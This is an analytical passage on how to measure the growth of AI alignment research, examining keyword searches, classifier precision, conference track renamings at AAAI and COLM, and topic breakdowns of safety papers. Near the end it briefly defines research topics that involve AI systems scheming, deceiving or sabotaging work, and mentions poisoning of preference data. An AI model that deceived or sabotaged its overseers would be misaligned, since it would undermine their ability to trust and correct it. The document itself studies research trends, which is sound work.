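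Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, also connect the growth to instruction tuning and RLHF at scale. They searched Google Scholar results from 2022 to January 2025 for four groups of phrases. One group covered the standard methods, such as RLHF, DPO and instruction tuning. The other three covered conflicts between objectives, disagreement between people, and the handling of ambiguous requests. The four groups were of similar size in 2022. By 2025 the standard methods made up 82.9% of the results, even though the other groups had grown about three- to fourfold.

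That is good evidence that the standard methods grew faster than their alternatives, but it does little to explain why. Every query required "LLM" or "large language model", so the searches missed alignment research on other kinds of systems, and any increase in the use of those two terms raised all four counts. The 2025 figure includes only what Google Scholar had indexed by the end of January.

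None of these series can separate the effects of open-weight models and chatbots, because both spread in 2023 and no count records which model a paper used or whether its authors needed access to the weights. Reading the methods sections of a few hundred papers would answer much of this question. The effect of public concern is even harder to isolate, because concern grew in the same months, partly in response to chatbots. It might also have changed what authors wrote in their abstracts more than the work they did. A researcher who would have described an attack on a model as a robustness problem in 2021 could describe the same attack as a safety problem in 2024, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts may then label the two papers differently.

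Growth estimates also depend on how the field is defined. ETO, which uses a much broader definition of AI safety, found that the number of articles with at least one author at an American organization grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number with at least one author at a Chinese organization grew by 365%.

### No yearly count of the word itself

These figures all cover topics or specific phrases. The word "alignment" has almost certainly spread through machine learning, but no one appears to have published yearly counts of the word on its own in titles, abstracts or author keywords, whether for arXiv, for OpenReview (the website where ICLR and other conferences post submissions and reviews) or for the ACL Anthology (the main archive of papers on computational linguistics). The best studies classify papers by topic instead.

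The closest thing to a growth rate for the keyword is a ranking by Kim and colleagues. It lists the 20 most common keywords that authors attached to their ICLR submissions in each year from 2018 to 2025, after merging abbreviations with their full forms. "Alignment" first made the list in 2025, together with "foundation model", "evaluation", "benchmark" and "in-context learning". "Large language model" had made it in 2023. Because the lists stop at 20, they give no figure for "alignment" before 2025, so they can't show how fast its use grew.

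Other keyword statistics give only an upper limit on how often "alignment" was used. *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference-data website Paper Copilot, lists the eight most frequent keywords among 11,672 submissions. "Alignment" is not on the list, and the eighth keyword, "Diffusion Models", appears on 161 submissions, so no single spelling of "alignment" can have appeared on more than about 1.4%. In Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, the eighth keyword appears on 329 of 19,809 submissions, which puts the limit at about 1.7%. These lists treat every spelling as a separate keyword, so "Alignment", "alignment", "AI alignment" and "LLM alignment" would be counted separately. In 2025, "Large Language Models", "LLM", "large language models" and two singular forms took five of the eight places, and the most common of them had less than a third of their combined total.

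A proper yearly series would not be hard to produce. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) offers a method, developed for words that language models overuse, such as "delve". The researchers searched titles, abstracts and keywords for every form of each word, starting from 2015 to avoid mistaking an older trend for a new one. They then divided each year's count by the total number of publications in the database for that year. The overuse of such words is also a reason for caution, since a word can become more common because writing habits change, even if the papers' subjects do not.

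González-Márquez and Kobak maintain a public ICLR dataset that now holds the titles, abstracts and keywords of 55,906 submissions from 2017 to 2026. Their original scheme had 45 classes, built from the 200 most frequent keywords, and none was for alignment. In October 2024, when they added the submissions for ICLR 2025, they created an "alignment" class and a separate one for safety. The size of the alignment class is not a count of the word's use, because the class combines the keywords "alignment" and "rlhf", and a paper that also has a rarer keyword goes into that keyword's class instead. Getting yearly figures would require counting the word in the abstracts and working out which sense each one used.

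## What a search for the word returns

Determining which sense of "alignment" an abstract uses takes much longer than finding the word, and few studies report how they did it. Dönmez and Falenska documented almost every stage of their search for research on "sociotechnical alignment", meaning work on whether the behavior of AI systems is socially desirable. They searched the ACL Anthology from 2022 to August 5, 2025.

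### From 34,135 abstracts to 281 papers

The Anthology had 37,260 entries for that period. The survey's main text gives this as the number of abstracts searched, but its appendix shows that Dönmez and Falenska dropped entries without an English abstract, which left 34,135. They searched for seven keywords: "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforcement", "preferences" and "sociotechnical". They cut some to a stem, so "align" also matched "aligned" and "aligns". They left out "norm" because it brought in too many irrelevant papers.

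The stem "align" alone occurs in 3,344 abstracts, almost one in ten. To get a manageable set, Dönmez and Falenska kept only papers that matched at least two of the seven keywords, a threshold they chose after checking a sample of 100 papers. That left 1,089 papers. They then ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, and discarded ten of the clusters as clearly about something else. Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged 497 to have an alignment focus. Of these, 291 had a social aspect, and 281 of those dealt only with text.

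The percentages in this table are the precision at each stage, first for alignment research in general and then for the survey's narrower topic.

| Stage | Papers left | Alignment focus | Sociotechnical and text-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| English abstracts | 34,135 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| At least two keywords | 1,089 | 46% | 26% |
| After topic clustering | 790 | 63% | 36% |
| After human reading | 497 | 100% | 57% |

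Counting every keyword match as an alignment paper would have given 1,089 papers, more than twice as many as the students accepted. The search's precision was at least 46%. The students did not read the 299 papers removed at the clustering stage, and if all of those had been about alignment, precision would have been 73%.

The students did not always agree on which papers had an alignment focus. Dönmez and Falenska measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average for the three pairs of students was 0.55 over the first 50 papers and, after they discussed their disagreements, 0.80 over the next 50. If two readers each accept 63% of papers, they will agree on about 53% by chance, and a kappa of 0.80 means they agree on about 91%. The students divided up the other 690 papers and worked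 individually. At that rate, a second reader would have classified roughly 65 of them differently, although disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total.

### What the search discarded and what it missed

The largest discarded cluster held 69 papers on models that combine images and text. The next largest were about reasoning (38 papers) and machine translation (33), and the rest covered agents, recommender systems, medicine, tutoring, summarization, code generation and the evaluation of generated text. Some of these papers presumably used "alignment" in an older technical sense. Others could have matched two keywords without containing "alignment", as a paper on recommender systems would if it mentioned users' "preferences" and "feedback".

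Discarding whole clusters also loses relevant papers. A paper that uses DPO to stop a model from describing objects that aren't in a photograph is alignment research in the broad sense, but a topic model could easily group it with other papers on images. Dönmez and Falenska had a good reason to accept this loss, since they wanted only papers on text, but that reason wouldn't apply to a count of all alignment research.

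The rule requiring two keywords probably lost more. Only 1,089 papers passed it, so the students never saw at least 2,255 of the 3,344 papers with "align" in the abstract. Many of these must have been irrelevant, but the rule would also have excluded a paper on "safety alignment" that mentions neither preferences nor feedback. If one in ten of the 2,255 had an alignment focus, the search missed about 225 papers, and its recall was at most 69%.

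Papers that match no keyword are even harder to find. The list does not include "safety", "jailbreak" or "deception", so an abstract about getting a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could easily match nothing. Dönmez and Falenska write that their approach gave high recall, but they do not report measuring it, and they concede that the approach may under-represent work that uses other terminology.

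Estimating how many alignment papers the search missed would require reading many abstracts. If it missed 300 among the roughly 33,000 papers it rejected, a random sample of 1,000 rejected abstracts would contain only about nine of them on average. Starting with the abstracts that contain "align" and no other keyword would be more efficient, because relevant papers should be much more common there.

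These percentages cannot be applied to other archives. Machine translation researchers publish in the ACL Anthology, so word alignment is a common subject there, whereas a search of a computer vision conference would return more papers on image registration. Dönmez and Falenska also do not give precision by year, which a researcher would need to turn a keyword count into a growth rate.

### A filter that disagrees with its own test

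Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much longer list of keywords because they needed a large set of papers from both fields to study how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model from Google, to check from each title and abstract whether the paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

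The safety list includes "AI alignment research" but not "alignment" by itself. The only other entries containing that word are "goal misalignment" and "value misalignment". A paper announcing a new method for "LLM alignment" would therefore match only if it also contained another phrase from the list, such as "human feedback". The list also includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in machine learning papers on every subject because researchers routinely set aside part of their data for both.

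Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. They report two rates for the safety keywords:

- The true positive rate, which is another name for recall, was 90.67%, or 68 of the 75 safety papers.
- The false positive rate, the fraction of off-topic papers that the search wrongly returns, was 41.3%.

The first figure is probably too favorable, because the safety papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, and a survey's vocabulary naturally fits the papers it cites.

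The 41.3% false positive rate conflicts with the results of the full search. At that rate, the safety keywords alone should have flagged around 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers. In Roytburg and Miller's table, the safety and ethics keywords together flagged 1,970, or 12.8%. The language model accepted 1,038 of those, which leaves 932 false positives among about 14,400 off-topic papers, a rate of about 6.5%.

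Chance can't explain the gap. At a rate of 6.5%, a random sample of 75 unrelated papers would contain about five false positives, compared with 31 at a rate of 41.3%.

Roytburg and Miller may instead have counted the 75 ethics papers as off-topic when they tested the safety keywords, which would make the figure 62 out of 150. If only five of the 62 were unrelated papers, the other 57 would be ethics papers, so 76% of the ethics papers would have contained a safety keyword. In the final collection, however, only 17% of the papers with an ethics keyword (609 of 3,568) also had a safety keyword. Overlap between the two fields might explain part of this difference, but not most of it.

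The most likely explanation is that the test and the full search matched keywords differently. For example, the test might have covered whole abstracts and the full search only titles, or the full search might have omitted the most general terms. Roytburg and Miller do not say which parts of a paper the filter searched. The ICLR results support this explanation. The keywords flagged 613 of 10,599 papers, and the language model accepted all but 11 of those. Searching all the abstracts for "testing" and "validation" would surely have returned more than 11 irrelevant papers.

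If the full search was narrower than the test, its recall was probably lower than 90.67%. The language model could not recover the missed papers, because it was given only papers that had already matched a keyword. The 6,442 papers may still be a good sample for studying who works with whom, but they are poorly suited to estimating how much safety research there is.

### Why false positives swamp a rare topic

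A false positive rate of 6.5% may sound harmless, but off-topic papers usually far outnumber the relevant ones. If p is the fraction of papers on the topic, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If 500 of 10,000 papers (5%) are on the topic, a search with Roytburg and Miller's true positive rate finds 453 of them. The table shows how many of the 9,500 off-topic papers the search also returns.

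| False positive rate | Off-topic papers returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 41.3% (the published test) | 3,924 | 10% |
| 6.5% (implied by the NeurIPS results) | 618 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 90% |

Nine out of ten results will be relevant only if the search wrongly returns no more than about one in every 200 off-topic papers, and few single words are that specific.

False positives can also hide growth. If the topic's true share of papers rises from 1% to 5%, the share that the search returns rises only from 41.8% to 43.8% at the highest of these false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 6.5%, it rises from 7.3% to 10.7%, so a fivefold increase looks like an increase of less than 50%.

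Dönmez and Falenska's two-keyword rule let through at most 592 irrelevant papers out of more than 33,000, a false positive rate of no more than 1.8%. More than half of the results were still irrelevant by the students' count, because so few papers in the Anthology are about alignment.

### AI-assisted writing and the verb "aligns"

A search for the stem "align" also returns sentences like "this result aligns with earlier findings", where the word has no technical meaning. Some evidence suggests that chatbots have made such sentences more common.

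Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had spread through scientific abstracts because researchers were writing with the help of large language models. They used 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ranked words by how much more common they had become between 2020 and 2024. Working down from the top, they set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 that lacked one.
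2. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Comparing the new abstracts with the originals showed which words ChatGPT overused.
3. They kept the words that were on both lists.

This left 21 words, among them "delves", "underscores" and "aligns". The frequency of "aligns" rose by a factor of 3.7, the smallest increase of the 21, from 1.55 to 5.68 occurrences per million words. Since very little biomedical research is about AI alignment, the growth of that field is unlikely to be the reason.

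The effect on a count is small, however. PubMed abstracts average about 195 words, so "aligns" went from roughly one abstract in 3,300 to one in 900, an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if the effect were ten times as large in machine learning, it would add less than one point, while almost 10% of ACL Anthology abstracts contain some form of "align". One point would still matter when measuring a topic that makes up only one or two percent of papers.

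The effect may well be larger in machine learning than in medicine. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) compared word frequencies in 2024 PubMed abstracts with those predicted from the 2021 to 2022 trend. It concluded that language models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts, and about 20% in computational fields. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li et al., 2026) analyzed the full texts of 2.5 million papers and found 796 words whose use surged after 2022, with the strongest changes in computer science. But neither study names "align" among its leading examples.

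Juzek and Ward's own figures also give some reason for doubt. Across all years, "aligns" already averaged 6.68 occurrences per million words in arXiv abstracts, almost exactly its frequency in the biomedical abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote. In a field that already used the word this often, writing with ChatGPT-3.5 might not have made it more common. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, used it about three times as often as ChatGPT-3.5.

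This evidence concerns a verb, and the noun "alignment" is probably less affected. Kobak and colleagues found that two thirds of the excess style words in 2024 were verbs, whereas the excess words of earlier years were mostly nouns connected with a subject, such as the pandemic. A search restricted to the noun should therefore avoid most of the problem, but it has lower recall and misses, for example, the InstructGPT and DPO papers.

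Subtracting a fixed percentage from every year's count would not solve the problem either, because the words favored in AI-assisted writing change over time. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 words associated with LLMs, not including "align", in articles from the publisher MDPI. Most became much more common after 2022, but 30 of the 80 declined in 2025. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025.

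Thelwall and Kousha also caution that a word can become more common because a new topic has emerged. In machine learning, preference tuning and AI-assisted writing spread at the same time, and both would make "align" more common. Counting the noun and the verb separately, in machine learning abstracts and in those of an unrelated field such as chemistry, would help tell the two effects apart.

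## Conference tracks, topic lists and workshops named after alignment

Conference organizers choose the headings under which authors submit papers, and they sometimes change them. One large conference named a safety track "AI Alignment" in 2025, and another removed the word from its list of topics in 2026. Such changes make it harder to track growth by counting the papers under an "alignment" heading, though this method would avoid the work of sorting abstracts by meaning.

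### A safety track with a new name

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a large annual conference on all areas of AI. Most papers go to its main track, but it also has special tracks with their own review criteria. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* introduced one for the 2023 conference. For 2024, AAAI added "responsible" to the name and asked for work on subjects such as uncertainty, formal verification, fairness and the failures of generative AI. For 2025, AAAI announced a special track on AI alignment. The announcement doesn't mention a predecessor, but the organizers probably adapted the 2024 call, because the paragraph on submission limits still contains that track's acronym, "SRRAI".

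The new call has a different starting point. The 2024 call was concerned with AI systems that fail under uncertainty or in unfamiliar conditions. The 2025 call is concerned with increasingly capable systems, whose goals and actions should match human values. Its stated aim is to put these problems on the same level as traditional research on AI capabilities. It lists eight topics:

- value alignment and reward modeling
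- scalable oversight and control, which means supervising systems as they become more capable
- robustness and security
- interpretability
- governance
- superintelligence
- evaluation
- participation, meaning a say for affected communities in which values AI systems follow

AAAI (2025) kept all eight topics and the four review criteria for the 2026 conference. Reviewers judge a paper's relevance to AI alignment, its engagement with earlier alignment research, the novelty of its method or analysis, and the quality of its evaluation. The first two criteria give authors a reason to present their work as alignment research, and probably to use the word "alignment".

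Authors must also choose between the special track and the main track when they submit, because the conference does not move papers between them. The number of papers in the special track therefore depends partly on where authors expect to find suitable reviewers, and it excludes alignment papers submitted to the main track.

### What the track published

The tables of contents list 109 papers for the last year under the old name (AAAI, 2024), 66 for the first year under the new name (AAAI, 2025), and 106 for the second (AAAI, 2026).

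The alignment track is small compared with the main track. Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview* lists 3,032 accepted papers out of 12,957 submissions, so the alignment track was about 2.2% of the main track's size. For 2026, AAAI (2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track, of which about 23,000 went through review, nearly twice as many as the year before. It does not give the number accepted, but page numbers allow an estimate. The main track comes first in the proceedings, and the alignment papers begin on page 37,204. If main-track papers averaged about 9.2 pages, as those in the alignment volume did, the main track had roughly 4,000 papers, and the alignment track was about 2.6% of its size.

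The same method works well for 2025, when the alignment papers began on page 27,188 and, according to AAAI (2025), filled 586 pages. That is 2.2% of the pages before them, which matches the share from Paper Copilot's figures. For 2024, the method gives 4.7%, assuming the main track came first that year too.

| Conference year | Name of track | Papers | Size relative to main track | Titles with a form of "align" | Preference tuning | Catastrophic risk |
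|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 109 | 4.7% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | AI Alignment | 66 | 2.2% | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| 2026 | AI Alignment | 106 | 2.6% | 40 | 11 | 4 |

The last two columns sort the papers by title alone. A paper is on preference tuning if its title mentions RLHF, DPO, human feedback, reward models or training on preferences, including attacks on such training. It is on catastrophic risk if its title mentions deception by AI systems, switching them off, misuse that could cause mass harm, or the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Such supervision includes weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one as a stand-in for people training superhuman AI. All remaining papers are "other".

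In the 2026 volume, the rule puts 11 papers (10%) under preference tuning, four (4%) under catastrophic risk and 91 (86%) under "other". Of the four catastrophic-risk papers, two are about scalable oversight, one about weak-to-strong generalization and one about testing whether language models can deceive.

A more generous reader could reclassify some titles. A paper on poisoning "LLM alignment" by flipping labels probably concerns preference data, though that term is not in its title. About six more titles, including one on "Machiavellian" agents and one on attacks against language model safeguards, might count as catastrophic risk, which would raise that category's share to about 9%. The rule leaves ordinary jailbreak papers under "other" because it is rarely clear from a title whether the harm in question is a rude answer or help with a weapon. But no plausible change to the rule would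 make either category a majority.

Much of the "other" group is recognizably about making AI systems safer or easier to understand, including work on jailbreaks, hidden backdoors, bias, moral reasoning and interpretability. Some of it is far from the topics in the call. The 2026 volume includes papers on grading Chinese essay writing by language models, explaining melanoma diagnoses, how well vision-language models perceive color, and attacks on programs that predict stock prices. The full papers may make the connection clearer, but a count of the track would include each of them as an alignment paper, just like a paper on scalable oversight.

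The word "alignment" in a title is a poor guide to the track's contents. A search of the 2026 titles for any form of "align" would return 40 of the 106 papers, but miss five of the 11 on preference tuning and all four on catastrophic risk. Searching abstracts would surely work better. Some titles in the track also use the word in its older senses. One 2026 paper proposes an "alignment metric" for the realism of 3D shapes, and one from 2025 is about "multimodal alignment", which concerns combining text with other kinds of data. "Superintelligence" was one of the eight topics in both years, but no paper in either volume has the word in its title.

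### The same papers under two names

AAAI's special track on safety had 109 papers in 2024, 66 in 2025 and 106 in 2026, but its name included "alignment" only in the last two years. Counting only tracks with "alignment" in their name therefore gives 0, 66 and 106, which looks like the rapid growth of a new field. Relative to the main track, the safety track was a little over half as large in 2026 as in 2024.

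Some of the research continued under the new name. The 2024 and 2026 volumes each have a paper on proving that a model withstands ℓ₀ attacks, which change only a few of the numbers in an input. Both also have papers on concept bottleneck models, which make predictions using concepts that people can understand. Three papers in the 2025 volume are about verifying neural networks, which the 2024 call mentioned but the alignment calls don't. Authors in 2024 could tag such a paper with the keyword "Formal Methods for AI Systems". In 2025 the nearest choices were "Robustness", "Safety Constraints" and "Other".

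The track's papers changed along with its name. By the rule above, the 2024 volume has no papers on preference tuning or catastrophic risk, while the 2025 volume has 14 on the two together, despite having fewer papers overall. The new call must have attracted some of these, since it named their topics. Others would probably have come anyway, because the 2024 papers were written by August 2023 and preference tuning grew very quickly over the following year. Three volumes from one conference aren't enough to separate the effect of the call from the effect of that growth. Sorting the main-track papers from the same years would help, because the track's new name couldn't explain a rise there.

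A track can also change in scope while keeping its name. For the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) kept the alignment track but expanded its list of topics from eight to ten and its keywords from 12 to 22. It replaced "Superintelligence" with "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research", meaning AI systems that help build better AI systems. Human–AI interaction and the behavior of many AI systems together became separate topics, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, became a keyword. In the main call for the same conference, AAAI describes the track differently and also invites work on economic incentives and international cooperation. If the 2027 volume is larger than the 2026 one, the wider range of subjects may be part of the reason.

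### From "All about alignment" to "All about training"

The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) dropped the word "alignment" from its topic list between its second meeting, in October 2025, and its third, in October 2026. The 2025 *Call for Papers* listed 18 topics, in which the word appears three times. The first topic, "All about alignment", covered several ways of training a model further, including reinforcement learning "(with human feedback)", as well as "in-context alignment", which works through the prompt. The 2026 *Call for Papers* has 17 topics, and the first is "All about training". The items under it are nearly the same, except that "(with human feedback)" is gone and "in-context alignment" has become "in-context learning". The second topic, on data, lost the phrase "alignment data" and gained a mention of post-training.

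The 2025 text comes from a development copy of the conference's website and the 2026 text from an unofficial mirror. The mirror's dates match those the general chair announced in *COLM 2026* (Artzi, 2026), but that announcement doesn't list topics. The final official wording could therefore differ in places.

COLM gives no reason for the change. The simplest explanation is that "training" had become the more accurate word. The 2025 heading already covered most of what developers do to a language model after pre-training, whether or not it involved human values. By then reinforcement learning often used rewards from programs that check answers, as Lambert's division of post-training reflects, and the deletion of "(with human feedback)" fits that development. The organizers may also have wanted to keep "alignment" for research on values and safety, but this seems less likely because the word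 does not appear elsewhere in the 2026 list.

COLM and AAAI have always used the heading "alignment" differently. This table shows where each conference would most naturally put five kinds of research, judging by the wording of its calls for papers.

| Research on | AAAI alignment track, 2026 | COLM, 2025 | COLM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Value alignment and reward modeling | Alignment | Training |
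| Attacks and defenses | Robustness and security | Safety | Safety |
| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight and control | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | Science of language models | Science of language models |
| Disagreement about values | Value alignment, or participation | Language models for everyone | Language models for everyone |

All five belong to alignment at AAAI, but only the first did at COLM, and only until 2025. Adding up the two conferences' "alignment" papers would combine a safety field with a set of training techniques.

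### How to count across a renaming

Suppose, with invented figures, that COLM accepted 100 papers under "All about alignment" in 2025 and 120 under "All about training" in 2026. A count of papers labelled "alignment" would drop from 100 to zero. Treating the two headings as one would give growth of 20%, which is much closer to the truth but may still be wrong, because the new heading could attract papers that the old one did not, such as those on pre-training.

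Sorting one year's papers under both lists takes some work, but it shows how much of the change comes from the list. Suppose a reader sorts all the 2025 papers again using the 2026 list. Ninety of the 100 alignment papers fit best under "training" and the other ten under "safety", while 15 papers from other headings move to "training". That heading would then have had 105 papers in 2025, so its growth to 120 is about 14%.

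The AI Safety Research Tracker applies one set of definitions to every year, so conference headings don't directly affect how it classifies papers. They can still have an indirect effect, because researchers who submit to an alignment track have a reason to write "alignment" in the abstract, and a classifier that uses the abstract may label the paper accordingly.

Counting the word across all venues also avoids the problem of headings, but search engine counts are too unreliable for this. *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log prompted by AAAI's call for 2026, compares Google hits for "alignment" in research publications with hits for "results", a word chosen to allow for the growth of research as a whole. Hits for "alignment" rose from 19,000 for 1970–1974 to 1.22 million for 2010–2014, then fell to 967,000 for 2020–2024, even though the word was spreading in machine learning.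 But the same search found only 760,000 hits for "results" in 2010–2014. It is hard to believe that more publications contained "alignment" than "results", so these totals can't support a conclusion about either word.

### Workshops and tutorials

Workshops follow trends faster than conference tracks do, because a small group of researchers can propose a workshop on any subject and give it any name. In 2025 alone, events at or around machine learning conferences applied "alignment" to different things.

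ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* took place on July 18, 2025. It brought together researchers from machine learning, cognitive science, behavioral psychology and economics to work on how people give feedback and how to model it mathematically. ICML lists a tutorial planned for the same conference, *Alignment Methods for Large Language Models*, as canceled. It would have introduced RLHF, DPO and their variants. Slides from NeurIPS present "bidirectional human-AI alignment", which means both fitting AI to people's specifications and helping people understand, criticize and adapt to AI. The second part falls outside the usual definition of AI alignment because it changes people rather than AI. FoPt's *Call for abstracts*, for the first workshop on the foundations of post-training, lists "alignment" first among its topics but does not use the word in its title.

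| Event in 2025 | Where "alignment" appears | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop on models of human feedback at ICML | Title | Learning from human feedback |
| Canceled tutorial on alignment methods at ICML | Title | Training with RLHF, DPO and related methods |
| Presentation on human–AI alignment at NeurIPS | Outline of the slides | People and AI adapting to each other |
| FoPt workshop on post-training | First topic in the call | Fine-tuning algorithms and methods applied while a model is running |

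Counting the titles in this table gives two alignment events and excludes FoPt, although FoPt's first topic overlaps heavily with the canceled tutorial. Its organizers could have called it a workshop on the foundations of alignment without changing the program. COLM's 2026 list suggests that more organizers may come to prefer "post-training" or "training" for this kind of work. If they do, the count of alignment events by title would start to fall even though events on the same topics continued.

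A workshop's title is also only a rough guide to what its papers are about. Most of the nearly 70 contributed papers at the ICML workshop deal with preferences, rewards or feedback, and many propose variants of DPO or RLHF. But the program also included an invited talk on pluralistic alignment, which means adapting models to people who disagree, and a paper on "full-stack alignment", which would bring institutions as well as AI systems into line with people's values. Another paper "aligns" neural representations of artistic style so that a program can group images by style, which is closer to representational alignment than to alignment with human goals. A further paper is about rewriting advertisements so that they rank higher when a language model retrieves them.

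## How much is preference tuning and how much is catastrophic risk

Most papers at the ICML workshop dealt with preferences, but only about one in ten titles in AAAI's 2026 alignment track did. Language models produced two much larger datasets by reading every abstract at several conferences. In both, just under a fifth of safety papers fall under "alignment training", the category closest to preference tuning. The share for catastrophic risk research in the same datasets ranges from 1% to over 40%, depending on which topics are counted.

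### How Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities. They collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: four on machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on computational linguistics and three on AI ethics. The machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the 69,290 papers.

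Silva and Oduro had language models sort the papers in two stages:

1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove a paper but not recover one. This gave 3,172 candidate safety papers.
2. A later version of the model reread the candidates, with a prompt of about 4,100 words, and scored whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the side notes, which left 2,182 confirmed safety papers. The model also gave each paper a main topic from a list of 19 and, where appropriate, a second one.

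Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They found 34 such papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The number rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, a factor of 3.6, close to the 3.7 in the AI Safety Research Tracker.

### Topics in the two datasets

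The Tracker also assigns each safety paper a topic, and most of its 17 topics match ones that Silva and Oduro used. Its 2,328 safety papers come from only three conferences but span 2019 to mid-2026.

| Main topic | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
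| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 (4.2%) | not a topic |
| Agent foundations | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
| Monitoring | 18 (0.8%) | 53 (2.3%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
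| Model organisms | 3 (0.1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | 1 (0.0%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All other topics | 60 (2.7%) | 81 (3.5%) |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Control means getting useful work out of an AI system that might be trying to sabotage that work. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior.

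The four topics most plainly about catastrophic risk are control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk. They account for 28 papers, or 1.3%, in Silva and Oduro's data. Silva and Oduro conclude that the risks behind the public case for AI safety are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed research. In the Tracker, the four topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3%.

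The Tracker's later end date probably explains part of this gap. Papers from 2026 make up 43% of its total, and its developers report that dangerous-capability evaluations and work on scheming grew from almost nothing. But if the 101 papers were spread over the years in proportion to all safety papers, about 58 would date from 2025 or earlier, twice as many as Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences. So the two classifiers probably also divide topics differently. For instance, Silva and Oduro have a topic for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, which could include some papers that the Tracker counts as dangerous-capability evaluations.

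Both figures leave out papers that are only partly about a risk topic. A paper about finding signs of deception inside a model could easily have interpretability as its main topic and deception as its second. Silva and Oduro counted only the 28 papers whose main topic is one of the four risk topics, and they don't report how many others have one as their second.

Alignment training also differs somewhat from preference tuning. Silva and Oduro made it the only topic in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning". Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities, such as how to make a pathogen. None of the other 18 topics is an obvious place for unlearning, so the 398 papers probably include some on it.

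There could be quite a few papers on unlearning. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by the consultancy Arb Research, lists 18 outputs on the topic from a single year. It lists the same number under "iterative alignment", its name for adjusting a model by optimizing its output, which includes preference tuning. But some work on preference tuning must have ended up under other topics. For example, a paper on poisoning RLHF data fits under red-teaming, and one on reward models for work that people can't check fits under scalable oversight.

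### The mix in 2020 and 2025

According to Silva and Oduro, the main focus of safety papers shifted from understanding models in 2020 to attacking or constraining them in 2025. The share of papers on interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The combined share of three other groups, which cover red-teaming, robustness, alignment training, safeguards and most evaluations, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

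The 2020 percentages describe only 34 papers, so each paper is worth almost three percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Turning the shares back into numbers of papers gives a different impression:

| Topic or group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | about 417 |
| Attacking, training, constraining and testing models | 6 | about 770 |
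| Agent foundations | 6 | about 8 |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Agent foundations stayed at a handful of papers a year while the research around it grew enormously. It had never been well represented at conferences; Kirchner and colleagues found that most theoretical work on alignment appeared on the Alignment Forum.

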